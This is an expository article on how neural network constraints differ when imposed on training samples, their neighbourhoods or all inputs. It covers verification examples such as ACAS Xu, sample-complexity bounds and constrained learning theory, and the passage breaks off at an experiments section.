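# Local and global constraints in neural network training: constraints on training samples and constraints on all inputs

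## Constraints on training samples, on their neighbourhoods and on all inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them from examples. Engineers often need the trained network to do more than give good answers on average. For example, a collision-avoidance network should never advise "clear" when another aircraft is dead ahead and closing, however rare that encounter was in the training data. Such requirements are called constraints, and a constraint is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs it covers. It may cover only the training examples, inputs close to those examples as well, or every input the network could receive. People easily confuse these cases because the written formulas can be identical except for what follows "for every". A network can satisfy a constraint at and around all its training examples and still violate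 it elsewhere.

### Three readings of one constraint

Write the network as a function $f_\theta$ from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights, or plainly as $f$ once training has fixed them. It alternates linear arithmetic with a simple nonlinear step, very often the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$. The training set $T$ is a finite collection of inputs $x$, usually with a label or target $y$ for each. The input domain $X$ holds every input that the application allows; for grey-scale images of $d$ pixels it is the cube $[0,1]^d$. A training loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far an output lies from its target, and ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

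$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y).$$

Every term evaluates the network at a member of $T$. The outputs anywhere else do not enter the sum.

A constraint $\varphi$ is a condition on an input and the network's output there, such as $f(x)\le 1$. With $\varphi(x)$ short for "the condition holds at $x$", the readings are:

$$\text{sample constraint:}\quad \forall x\in T:\ \varphi(x)$$

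$$\text{neighbourhood constraint:}\quad \forall x\in T\ \ \forall z\in X \text{ with } \|z-x\|\le\varepsilon:\ \varphi(z)$$

$$\text{whole-domain constraint:}\quad \forall z\in X:\ \varphi(z)$$

The radius of the neighbourhood is $\varepsilon$. If the condition involves a label, as in "the network assigns class $y$", the point $z$ takes the label of the sample $x$ whose neighbourhood contains it. In the whole-domain version, an engineer may replace $X$ with a smaller region of interest, as long as that region is defined without reference to training samples.

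*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines a property as a pair of sets, one of inputs and one of permitted outputs. A network satisfies the property if every input in the first set produces an output in the second, and an input for which this fails is a counterexample. The three readings of $f(x)\le 1$ have the same permitted outputs and differ only in their input sets. The input set is a finite list of points for the sample constraint, a collection of small balls for the neighbourhood constraint, and all of $X$ for the whole-domain constraint. Each of these sets contains the one before it (given that the samples lie in $X$), so the whole-domain constraint implies the neighbourhood constraint, which in turn implies the sample constraint.

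How a constraint can be checked depends on the size of the input set. A sample constraint can be checked by running the network once on each member of $T$. A ball or cube of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so finitely many runs may find a counterexample but cannot prove that the constraint holds. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) distinguish between falsifiers and verifiers. A falsifier searches for counterexamples but may miss one. A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the property is proved.

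Training methods often blur the distinction between constraints on training samples and constraints on all inputs, because a loss can only be computed over finitely many inputs. One common shortcut replaces "for every input" with "for every input in the current minibatch", the few samples used in a training step. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) point out in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that this shortcut is unsound, because a loss of zero no longer guarantees that the engineer's original formula holds.

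### A network that passes two of the checks

A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to separate the readings. On the domain $X=[0,1]$, let

$$f(x)=16\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.125)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.25)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.375)],$$

let the training inputs be 0, 0.5 and 1, and let the constraint be $f(x)\le 1$.

Below 0.125 all three units output zero, so $f$ is zero. Between 0.125 and 0.25 only the first unit is active and $f$ climbs with slope 16. At 0.25 the second unit switches on with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so the slope flips to $-16$. At 0.375 the third unit cancels what remains, and $f$ stays at zero from there to the end of the domain. The graph is flat except for one triangular spike:

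| $x$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sample constraint holds because $f$ is 0 at all three training inputs. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the neighbourhoods are $[0,0.1]$, $[0.4,0.6]$ and $[0.9,1]$, and $f$ is 0 throughout them, so the neighbourhood constraint holds too. The whole-domain constraint fails because $f(0.25)=2$, and $f$ exceeds 1 everywhere between 0.1875 and 0.3125, an eighth of the domain.

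More training on the same data would not help. Suppose the targets at the three samples are also 0 and the loss is the squared error. The loss is then zero, and so is any penalty for exceeding 1 at or near the samples. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is also zero here, so the weights stay the same.

A larger radius would expose the spike, since any $\varepsilon$ above 0.1875 reaches into the bad interval, and at $\varepsilon=0.25$ the neighbourhoods cover all of $[0,1]$. But increasing $\varepsilon$ is not a general solution, for two reasons. First, if the constraint depends on labels, wide neighbourhoods can contradict each other. If the samples at 0 and 0.5 had different classes, a radius of 0.25 would require both classes at the point halfway between them. Second, real input spaces have far more than one dimension. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen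 (2024) argue in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot practically cover such a space, and that robustness in the checked neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in the others.

### The clash over "local" and "global"

The literature has no settled vocabulary for any of this, and its two favourite words change meaning from author to author. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, a paper on a system that turns logical formulas into a training loss, sort constraints by their variables. In a "training set constraint" every variable refers to a sample. A "global constraint" has at least one further variable $z$ and must hold for all values of $z$. Their constraint about cars, for networks that classify small photographs, shows the two forms side by side. The training set version is

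$$y=\text{car}\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{logit}(x)_{\text{truck}}>\mathrm{logit}(x)_{\text{dog}}+\delta,$$

where a logit is the network's raw score for a class: given a photograph of a car, the network should find "truck" more plausible than "dog", by a margin $\delta$. The global version puts "for all valid images $z$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$" in front and writes $z$ for $x$ inside the scores. The label still belongs to $x$.

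The definition of "global" does not specify how far $z$ may be from the data, but in their supervised experiments, three of the four global constraints confine $z$ to boxes around samples, and the fourth confines it to the line segment between two samples. In the one-dimensional example above, a network could satisfy a global constraint over such boxes and still output 2 where the limit is 1.

The two robustness constraints in the same list differ in both the condition they impose and the range of inputs they cover. The training set version requires similar output distributions for two samples that are close to each other. The global version requires a high enough probability of the correct label at every $z$ near one sample. Comparing their results therefore does not isolate the effect of range. The two versions of the constraint about cars are better suited to that comparison.

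Verification researchers use the words the other way round. Boetius and Leue call a specification local if it applies only to small regions around known inputs, as most of the "global" constraints in *DL2* do, and global if it covers the entire input domain. Dana Drachsler-Cohen has used both conventions, as a coauthor of *DL2* and of the 2024 paper with Kabaha, where global robustness concerns all possible inputs. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) follows the verification convention and calls a property global when fixed limits on each input define its region, with no data point at the centre.

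*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes "global" to mean all meaningful inputs, and gives a statistical guarantee over them. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several definitions of robustness, including a statistical summary of the sizes of the robust neighbourhoods around many test inputs, and concludes that the field still lacks a precise definition. In hierarchical classification, according to *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a local approach trains several small classifiers and a global approach trains one large one, so the terms do not refer to the range of a constraint.

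| Source | Its term | Inputs covered | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | training set constraint | training samples | sample |
| Fischer and colleagues | global constraint | mostly points within ε of samples | neighbourhood |
| Boetius and Leue | local specification | small regions around known inputs | neighbourhood |
| Boetius and Leue | global specification | the entire input domain | whole-domain |
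| Flinkow and colleagues (2025) | global property | a region with fixed limits | whole-domain |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | global robustness | all inputs classified with enough confidence | whole-domain |

Work on both training and verification still usually applies constraints to neighbourhoods of data points. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) interprets its constraint loss as a requirement on all points in a ball around each data point. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that most verification work targets local robustness.

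### Every input, or almost every input

A constraint on "every" input can cover the whole domain or only almost every input drawn from the data distribution. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to satisfy loss constraints with probability one over the data distribution. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) writes the same requirement as $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\le c$ for almost every pair $(x,y)$. This is much stricter than a limit on the average loss, under which low loss in one region can offset violations in another, but it is weaker than a constraint on the whole domain.

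The spike shows by how much. If inputs arrive uniformly over $[0,1]$, one in eight violates $f(x)\le 1$, and the almost-everywhere constraint fails along with the whole-domain one. If the distribution never produces a value between 0.1875 and 0.3125, the network satisfies the constraint with probability one, spike and all. For a continuous network and a limit of the form "at most $c$", the two demands come apart only over inputs that the distribution rules out. (A strict limit can also fail at isolated points: $f(x)<2$ fails at 0.25 alone, which a uniform distribution hits with probability zero.)

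Boetius and Leue think those excluded inputs matter, because a network in use will very likely meet inputs unlike any in its data. The case against this view is strongest for images, since most of the cube $[0,1]^d$ looks like static that no camera will ever produce. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept that one might prefer to restrict the constraint to meaningful images, but this would require a formal description of such images, and generally none exists. They therefore use the full domain as a safe overestimate. A proof over the full domain also holds for every meaningful image, but a counterexample may be static that is irrelevant in practice.

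Others accept a probability below one and try to bound it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe when the input follows a known distribution. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes such probabilistic guarantees from worst-case ones, which hold even for the most extreme inputs.

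### Requirements that need no labelled example

Constraints for image classifiers rely on neighbourhoods because nobody can write down a formula for the set of pixel arrays that show a car. Instead, they take a photograph labelled "car" and require the classifier to give nearby images the same label.

Many requirements make sense at any input, even where the right answer is unknown. An upper limit on an output, such as $f(x)\le 1$, is one example. Constraints on control systems are often of this type because, as Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues observe, sensor readings have a physical meaning that pixels lack. An engineer can describe a dangerous situation by ranges of distance, angle and speed.

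The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. According to *Reluplex* (2017), a paper that presents an early verifier, the system's lookup table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two select the network, with nine time values and five advisories giving 45 combinations. The other five are the network's inputs. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in all and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of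 conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

One of the ten properties in *Reluplex* concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its region is a box in the five inputs:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees either side of dead ahead;
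- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where $\pi$ would be exactly opposite;
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed of at least 960.

At every point of this box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This property refers to no training samples or labels. It allows any of the other four advisories, so it does not specify which turn is correct. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues consider this typical of controllers, where the aim is to rule out unsafe actions and allow any others. They also mention that the ACAS Xu training data are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check a constraint on the training samples, but they can check this property if they have the networks and the box.

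This box is small, but others among the ten properties are larger. One property forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, and it applies at any distance from 0 to 60,760 feet and at all values of both angles. The limits in both cases describe the encounter and do not depend on the data, so both properties are whole-domain constraints over a stated region. Earlier certification work on the system ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* notes that even that many tests cannot show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

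### Constraints that compare inputs

The limit on $f(x)$ and the ACAS Xu properties can be checked one input at a time, by looking at the network's output for that input. A relational constraint, which verification researchers call a hyperproperty, compares the outputs at two or more inputs. One example is monotonicity, such as the requirement that an estimated price never fall as floor area grows and all else stays equal. Boetius and Leue also give a fairness rule that people whose records differ only in a sensitive attribute must receive the same classification. If the attribute has more than two values, the rule compares more than two inputs at once. A counterexample to a relational constraint is therefore a pair or longer tuple of inputs, and the output for each input need not be wrong on its own.

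This distinction cuts across the three readings. Take the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output may change:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Fischer and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition both to pairs of training samples $x$ and $x'$ and to any $z$ near $x$ paired with any $z'$ near $x'$. The network with the spike again satisfies both versions, for any $L$, even zero, because its output is 0 at and around every sample. Over the whole domain it needs $L=16$, because the inputs 0.125 and 0.25 are 0.125 apart and their outputs differ by 2.

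When robustness is required only in the neighbourhood of a sample $x$, that sample is fixed and its class is known, so running the network once at a nearby input $z$ shows whether $z$ is a counterexample. When robustness is required over the whole domain, $x$ varies as well as $z$, and the constraint becomes relational, meaning that it compares the network's outputs at two inputs.

If the robustness constraint on neighbourhoods of training samples is extended to all inputs without rewording, only constant classifiers can satisfy it. Suppose a classifier had to give the same class to any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other, anywhere in the cube of images. Any two images can be joined by a straight line divided into steps shorter than $\varepsilon$. The class cannot change at any step, so both images must have the same class. A useful classifier has decision boundaries, and a small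 perturbation can change the class of inputs right beside them.

Researchers have fixed the definition in several ways. Fukuda and colleagues make no reference to classes and require that whenever two inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the output differs by at most $\delta$. The network with the spike satisfies this for $\varepsilon=0.05$ if $\delta$ is 0.8 or more, since its steepest slope is 16. Boetius and Leue formalise another fix, in which the classifier has an extra output meaning "not robust here" and inputs that receive it are exempt from the requirement. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen still require the class to stay the same, but only where the winning score beats the runner-up by at least some margin, and they compute the smallest margin for which this requirement holds.

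## Theory: what finitely many samples can show about all inputs

A spike like the one in the example above fits into any ReLU network. Take a network $f$ with $d$ inputs, a finite list of inputs with the outputs that $f$ gives there, and some other input $q$. A second network can match every output on the list and still take any value whatever at $q$. One way to build it is to add a bump to $f$:

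$$b(z)=h\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|z_i-q_i|\Big).$$

Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLU units, since $|t|=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. The bump has height $h$ at $q$ and is zero wherever the coordinate distances from $q$ add up to $r$ or more, so a small enough $r$ makes it zero at every input on the list. Outputs at finitely many points therefore cannot prove a constraint on a box or a ball without some further fact about the network.

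### Knowing that the function is a network

A limit on the size of the weights rules out the narrowest bumps, because a tall, narrow bump needs large weights. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, worked out how far this helps. They ask how many point samples any algorithm would need to reconstruct an unknown network to within a fixed error at every input in $[0,1]^d$, if it knows the architecture and a limit $c$ on the size of each weight. For $K$ layers of width up to $3d$ and an error of at most 1/1024, the number of samples is at least

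$$2^d\cdot c^{dK}\cdot(3d)^{d(K-2)}.$$

With 15 inputs, seven layers and $c=2$, this is about $10^{160}$. The same bound holds if the algorithm can choose each sample after seeing the earlier outputs.

The exponent $d$ has a geometric explanation. Limiting the weights also limits the network's slope, so a bump of a given height has a minimum width. The number of separate places in the cube where such a bump would fit grows exponentially with $d$, and an algorithm that takes no sample in one of those places cannot detect a bump there.

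A small average error requires far fewer samples, and the number grows only polynomially in $d$. To show the difference between average and largest error, Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, almost seventy times the average. A test score is also an average, so a network can score well and still make errors this large on some inputs.

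The theorem applies only to families that contain all networks of a given shape. In some other families, a few samples determine the whole function. For example, $m$ samples determine a polynomial of degree less than $m$. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm sees only outputs, whereas an engineer who trained the network has its weights too.

### Linear functions: one inequality for a whole region

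With the weights in hand, the simplest case has an exact answer. Let the constraint be $w\cdot z+c\ge 0$ for every $z$ in a box with $l_i\le z_i\le u_i$. Each coordinate contributes its own term to the sum, so each term can take its smallest value independently of the others:

$$\min_{z}\,(w\cdot z+c)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i).$$

The constraint holds at every point of the box if and only if this minimum is non-negative. For $3z_1-2z_2+1$ on the unit square, the minimum is $0-2+1=-1$, at the corner $(0,1)$, so the constraint fails. A box has $2^d$ corners, but the formula finds the worst one with $d$ comparisons.

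Glenn Fung, Olvi Mangasarian and Jude Shavlik used a reduction of this kind in 2002 to train knowledge-based support vector machines. A linear support vector machine classifies an input $z$ by the sign of a score $w\cdot z+c$, and is trained to score at least 1 on each positive sample and at most −1 on each negative sample. The knowledge-based version also accepts expert rules, such as "every patient whose measurements fall in this region belongs to the positive class". Linear inequalities $Bz\le b$ describe the region, which may contain no training samples.

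The rule requires $w\cdot z+c\ge1$ at infinitely many points. By the duality theorem of linear programming, if the region is not empty, this is equivalent to the existence of a vector $v\ge0$ with

$$B^{\top}v=-w\quad\text{and}\quad b\cdot v\le c-1.$$

It is easy to see that such a $v$ is sufficient: for any $z$ in the region, $w\cdot z=-v\cdot Bz\ge-v\cdot b\ge 1-c$. Both conditions are linear in $w$, $c$ and $v$, so the trainer adds $v$ to the unknowns and solves a convex problem with finitely many constraints. The solution obeys the rule throughout the region, including the parts without data. (In practice the trainer can also allow some violation of the rule at a cost, in case the expert is wrong, and then loses the guarantee.)

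A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. The same reduction works on each piece, but there may be far too many pieces to go through.

### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

If the network is not linear but its slope has a known limit, samples on a grid can prove a constraint. Write the constraint as $g(z)\ge0$; for the limit $f(z)\le1$, take $g=1-f$. Suppose that $g$ changes by at most $L$ times the largest coordinate difference between two inputs. Cut the unit cube into equal cells of side $s$ and evaluate $g$ at the centre of each. No point in a cell is further than $s/2$ from the centre in any coordinate. If $g$ is at least $m$ at every centre, then everywhere in the cube

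$$g(z)\ \ge\ m-\frac{Ls}{2},$$

which is non-negative when $s\le 2m/L$. The margin $m$ at the centres pays for whatever $g$ may do between them.

With $L=10$ and $m=0.1$, cells of side 0.02 suffice, so the grid needs $50^d$ points. This gives 2,500 points for two inputs and 312.5 million for five, the number of inputs of an ACAS Xu network. A computer can evaluate a small network that many times. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the count is about $10^{1332}$. If $L$ refers to Euclidean distance, the corners of a cell are $\sqrt d$ times as far from its centre, so the cells must shrink by that factor. This raises the count for five inputs to about 17.6 billion.

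Uneven grids need considerably fewer cells than even ones, but the number still grows exponentially with dimension. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) split only the cells where their computed bounds were still too loose, yet the number of cells rose from 607 in two dimensions to 342,208 in five. Better placement cannot remove the exponential growth in general, because the lower bound of Berner and colleagues holds for any choice of points.

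The argument also needs a value of $L$ that is certain to be large enough. The steepest slope between pairs of samples is only a lower bound. For the spike network, the slope between any two of the three training inputs is 0, but the true constant is 16. Multiplying the absolute weights along each path through that network and adding up the products gives 64, which is safe but four times too large. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of four multiplies the number of grid points by $4^d$, which is 1,024 when $d = 5$.

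### Random samples of a fixed network

Random sampling avoids the dependence on $d$ but gives a weaker conclusion. Let $P$ be a distribution over inputs, and let a network's violation rate be the probability that an input drawn from $P$ violates the constraint. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on this rate and no longer the radius of a neighbourhood.

Suppose the violation rate is above $\varepsilon$. Each independent sample then passes with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and all $N$ pass with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le e^{-\varepsilon N}$. This is at most $\delta$ if

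$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

So if $N$ samples show no violation, the tester can conclude that the violation rate is at most $\varepsilon$. This procedure passes a network with a higher violation rate with probability at most $\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.000001$, about 138,000 samples are enough. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs, the size of the network or a Lipschitz constant. If the 1.5 million simulated encounters in the earlier certification work on ACAS Xu had been independent and free of violations, they would have bounded the failure rate at about one in 109,000 encounters for the same $\delta$.

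A region with small probability can still be wide. In five dimensions, a box with equal sides that holds 0.0001 of the unit cube's volume has sides of length 0.16. In 784 dimensions, the sides are 0.988 long, so the box spans nearly the full range of every pixel.

The samples must also be fresh, meaning they played no part in choosing the network. If an engineer finds a violation, retrains, and tests again on the same samples, the formula no longer applies, because the new network may have learned those samples. The engineer can instead fix a list of $k$ candidate networks before sampling and require a failure probability of $\delta/k$ for each. The chance that any bad candidate passes is then at most $\delta$, and $N$ rises only to $\ln(k/\delta)/\varepsilon$, which is 207,000 samples for 1,000 candidates. But no finite list can cover the continuous range of weights that training chooses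 from.

### When the samples also choose the parameters

Control engineers have studied this problem as the scenario approach: draw $N$ random situations, impose the constraint in each of them, and optimise. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, gave an explicit limit on how much of the full set of constraints the resulting solution may violate. Their result requires a convex program, in which the average of any two permitted solutions is again permitted and the quantity to minimise is convex too. Three years later, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the exact probability for the worst class of such problems. For $p$ free parameters, the chance that the optimal solution has a violation rate above $\varepsilon$ is at most

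$$\sum_{j=0}^{p-1}\binom{N}{j}\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-j}.$$

With $p=1$ the sum reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the expression for a fixed network. More parameters require more samples because some of the samples help determine the solution. In a convex program, at most $p$ samples are support constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would change the optimum. The solution would be the same without the others, so they act much like fresh tests.

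Kong and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2\,(\ln(1/\delta)+p)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 100 parameters and the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the bound requires 2.28 million samples, more than sixteen times as many as for a fixed network. The bound is applied to the last layer of a network whose earlier layers are already fixed. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so each sampled input adds linear constraints on those weights.

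This argument fails when all the weights are trained, because weights in successive layers multiply each other, so the set of permitted weights may not be convex. For example, let $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with the constraint $f(1)\le1$. The settings $a=4,\ w=0.2$ and $a=0.2,\ w=4$ both give $f(1)=0.8$, but their average, $a=w=2.1$, gives $f(1)=4.41$, which violates the constraint.

*Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) points out that the proof uses convexity only to cap the number of support constraints at $p$. If another argument supplied a cap for a non-convex problem, the rest of the proof would still hold, but such a cap may not exist. In *A scenario approach for non-convex control design*, Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014) construct an example with convex sampled constraints and a non-convex cost in which the number of support constraints has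 no upper limit. The exact bound also holds only for the optimum, which gradient descent on a network is not guaranteed to reach.

An older route covers non-convex problems and every solution that satisfies the sampled constraints, optimal or not. It replaces $p$ with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $\xi$, the largest number of inputs on which the family of networks can produce every possible pattern of passes and violations. As Grammatico and colleagues state it, the condition is

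$$N\ \ge\ \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\Big(\xi\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

The VC dimension may be infinite or hard to estimate, and it is very large for large networks. The table compares the conditions for $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.000001$, including a sharper version of the convex bound from the same paper.

| What the guarantee covers | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| one network fixed in advance | 138,000 |
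| any of 1,000 networks fixed in advance | 207,000 |
| optimum of a convex program, 100 parameters, sharper bound | 1.78 million |
| optimum of a convex program, 100 parameters, simpler bound | 2.28 million |
| any solution that fits the samples, VC dimension 100 | 47 million |
| any solution that fits the samples, VC dimension one million | 468 billion |

Two newer lines of work try to avoid bounds that depend on the number of parameters. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) uses a theory in which the guarantee is computed after the solution is found and depends on its complexity, the size of the smallest subset of samples that leads to the same solution. A low complexity gives a strong guarantee even without convexity. Finding the smallest subset can be a very hard combinatorial problem, and in a non-convex problem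 the subset may include samples whose constraints are not tight at the solution. A larger subset that leads to the same solution also gives a valid guarantee, but a weaker one. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) derives bounds that do not explicitly depend on the number of variables and do not require the solver to have found the optimum.

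A simpler solution for a trained network is to test it once on 138,000 held-out samples. Learning theory addresses the separate problem of how to train a network that will pass.

### Learning under constraints

In classical learning theory, a family of functions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, for any distribution, enough samples let a learner come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average loss in the family, with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) adds constraints to this definition. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a PAC constrained (PACC) learner must return a function that nearly satisfies the constraints and whose average loss exceeds the best achievable under them by at most $\varepsilon$. Nearly satisfying the constraints means that a limit on an average holds to within $\varepsilon$,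 and a limit on individual inputs holds on a set of inputs with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Their main theorem states that constraints do not make learning harder. Any PAC learnable family is PACC learnable, and the learner can simply impose the constraints on the samples, with a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{\xi+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The square makes this much more demanding than the scenario formulas. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ alone is 100 million.

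*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample for limits on averages. It considers a family with only two members. The better one has a loss of 1/16 and meets both of its average constraints exactly at their limits. In the sampled problem, it meets both only if a certain random average is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The learner therefore picks the other member, with a loss of 1/8, however much data it has. Constraints on individual inputs avoid this problem, because a function that satisfies such a constraint at almost every input also satisfies it at the samples.

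### Everywhere Learning

For pointwise constraints, by contrast, the sampled problem is too easy. It omits the constraint at every input outside the sample, so the learner may reach a lower loss than any function that satisfies the full constraint. Boero and colleagues, who require constraints to hold with probability one over the data, therefore tighten the definition of PACC learning. They require the loss to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true constrained optimum in either direction, so a loss too far below the optimum also counts as a failure.

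The usual tool for such results is uniform convergence, meaning that sample averages approach true averages at a known rate for all functions in the family at once. This is enough for ordinary PAC learning, but Boero and colleagues show that it is not enough here, using an example with a single parameter $\theta$. The task is to minimise $(\theta-1)^2$ subject to $\theta\le x$ for almost every $x$, where $x$ is random on $[0,1]$ and comes arbitrarily close to 0. The true solution is $\theta=0$, with a value of 1. A learner with $N$ samples can only require that $\theta\le x_{\min}$, where $x_{\min}$ is the smallest sample, so it reports the value $(1-x_{\min})^2$.

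The size of this error depends on how often $x$ falls near 0. If $x$ is uniform, a million samples bring $x_{\min}$ down to about 0.000001. If the probability of a value below $x$ shrinks like $e^{-1/x}$, a million samples bring it down only to about 0.07, and halving that takes a trillion. Convergence is even slower for some other distributions, so no sample size works for all of them. Uniform convergence holds in every case, because the objective does not depend on $x$ and the average of $\theta-x$ converges at the usual rate. The violation rate is also small, since after $N$ samples the chance of a new $x$ below $x_{\min}$ is about $1/N$ whatever the distribution. But the samples can still give a poor estimate of how good a truly feasible solution can be.

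The analysis explains this failure with Lagrange multipliers. Training under constraints can take the form of a weighted penalty,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_0(f,z)]+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(z)\,\ell(f,z)],$$

where $z$ is an input with its label, $\ell_0$ is the ordinary loss, $\ell$ is positive where the constraint fails, and $\lambda(z)\ge0$ is the multiplier. With $N$ samples there are $N$ multipliers. The algorithm alternates between lowering this sum by changing the weights and raising the multipliers of samples that violate the constraint, so stubborn samples count for more and more.

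At the optimum, $\lambda(z)$ measures how much the best achievable loss improves when the constraint is relaxed at $z$, divided by the probability of sampling $z$. A large multiplier marks an input that strongly affects the solution but rarely appears in the data. In the one-parameter example, all the weight is at $x=0$. Moving the limit there from 0 to 0.01 lowers the optimal value by about 0.02, but the probability of drawing exactly 0 is zero, so the multiplier is infinite. If the multipliers stay below some $\gamma$, uniform convergence is enough, and the error in the optimal value of the penalised problem is at most $2\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta$, where $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ are the convergence rates for the loss and the constraint.

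Since nothing ensures such a limit, Boero and colleagues impose one by clipping each multiplier at $\gamma$. They prove that clipping amounts to solving a different problem, in which the learner may violate the constraint at $z$ by any amount $u(z)$ but incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ times the average violation. A penalty of this form tends to concentrate the violations on a few samples. In one illustration, a polynomial fitted to noisy points of a sine wave became smoother and closer to the wave when clipping relaxed the constraints at a small fraction of the points.

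But the guarantee now applies to the relaxed problem, and its solution can badly violate the original constraint. In the one-parameter example with uniform $x$, the relaxed solution is $\theta=2/(2+\gamma)$, which is also its violation rate. With $\gamma=1$, it violates the constraint on two thirds of inputs. Reducing the rate to 1% requires $\gamma=198$, and the error bound grows in proportion to $\gamma$. Clipping allows violations where the constraint is hardest to satisfy, which may be where the engineer wanted it to hold.

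For neural networks, the theory is weaker in two more ways. First, the guarantee on the loss includes an error term that depends on how well the networks can approximate averages of one another, and more data does not reduce it. Second, for the multiplier method used in practice, the theorem guarantees that at least one minimiser of the penalised loss is good, but not that training finds it. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, attribute the remaining error to a conflict between the multiplier method, which requires a very rich family of functions, and generalisation from samples, which requires a restricted one. They remove the error in some cases by letting the family grow with the amount of data, but these cases involve kernel methods and constraints on averages. They also prove that for families this rich, no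 single sample size is enough for every distribution, even without constraints.

### Experiments with a constraint on every sample

Boero and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a programming task. The tasks come from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer from HumanEval. The method constrains the classifier's loss on each sample. They compared it with ordinary training on the average loss, using ten random seeds.

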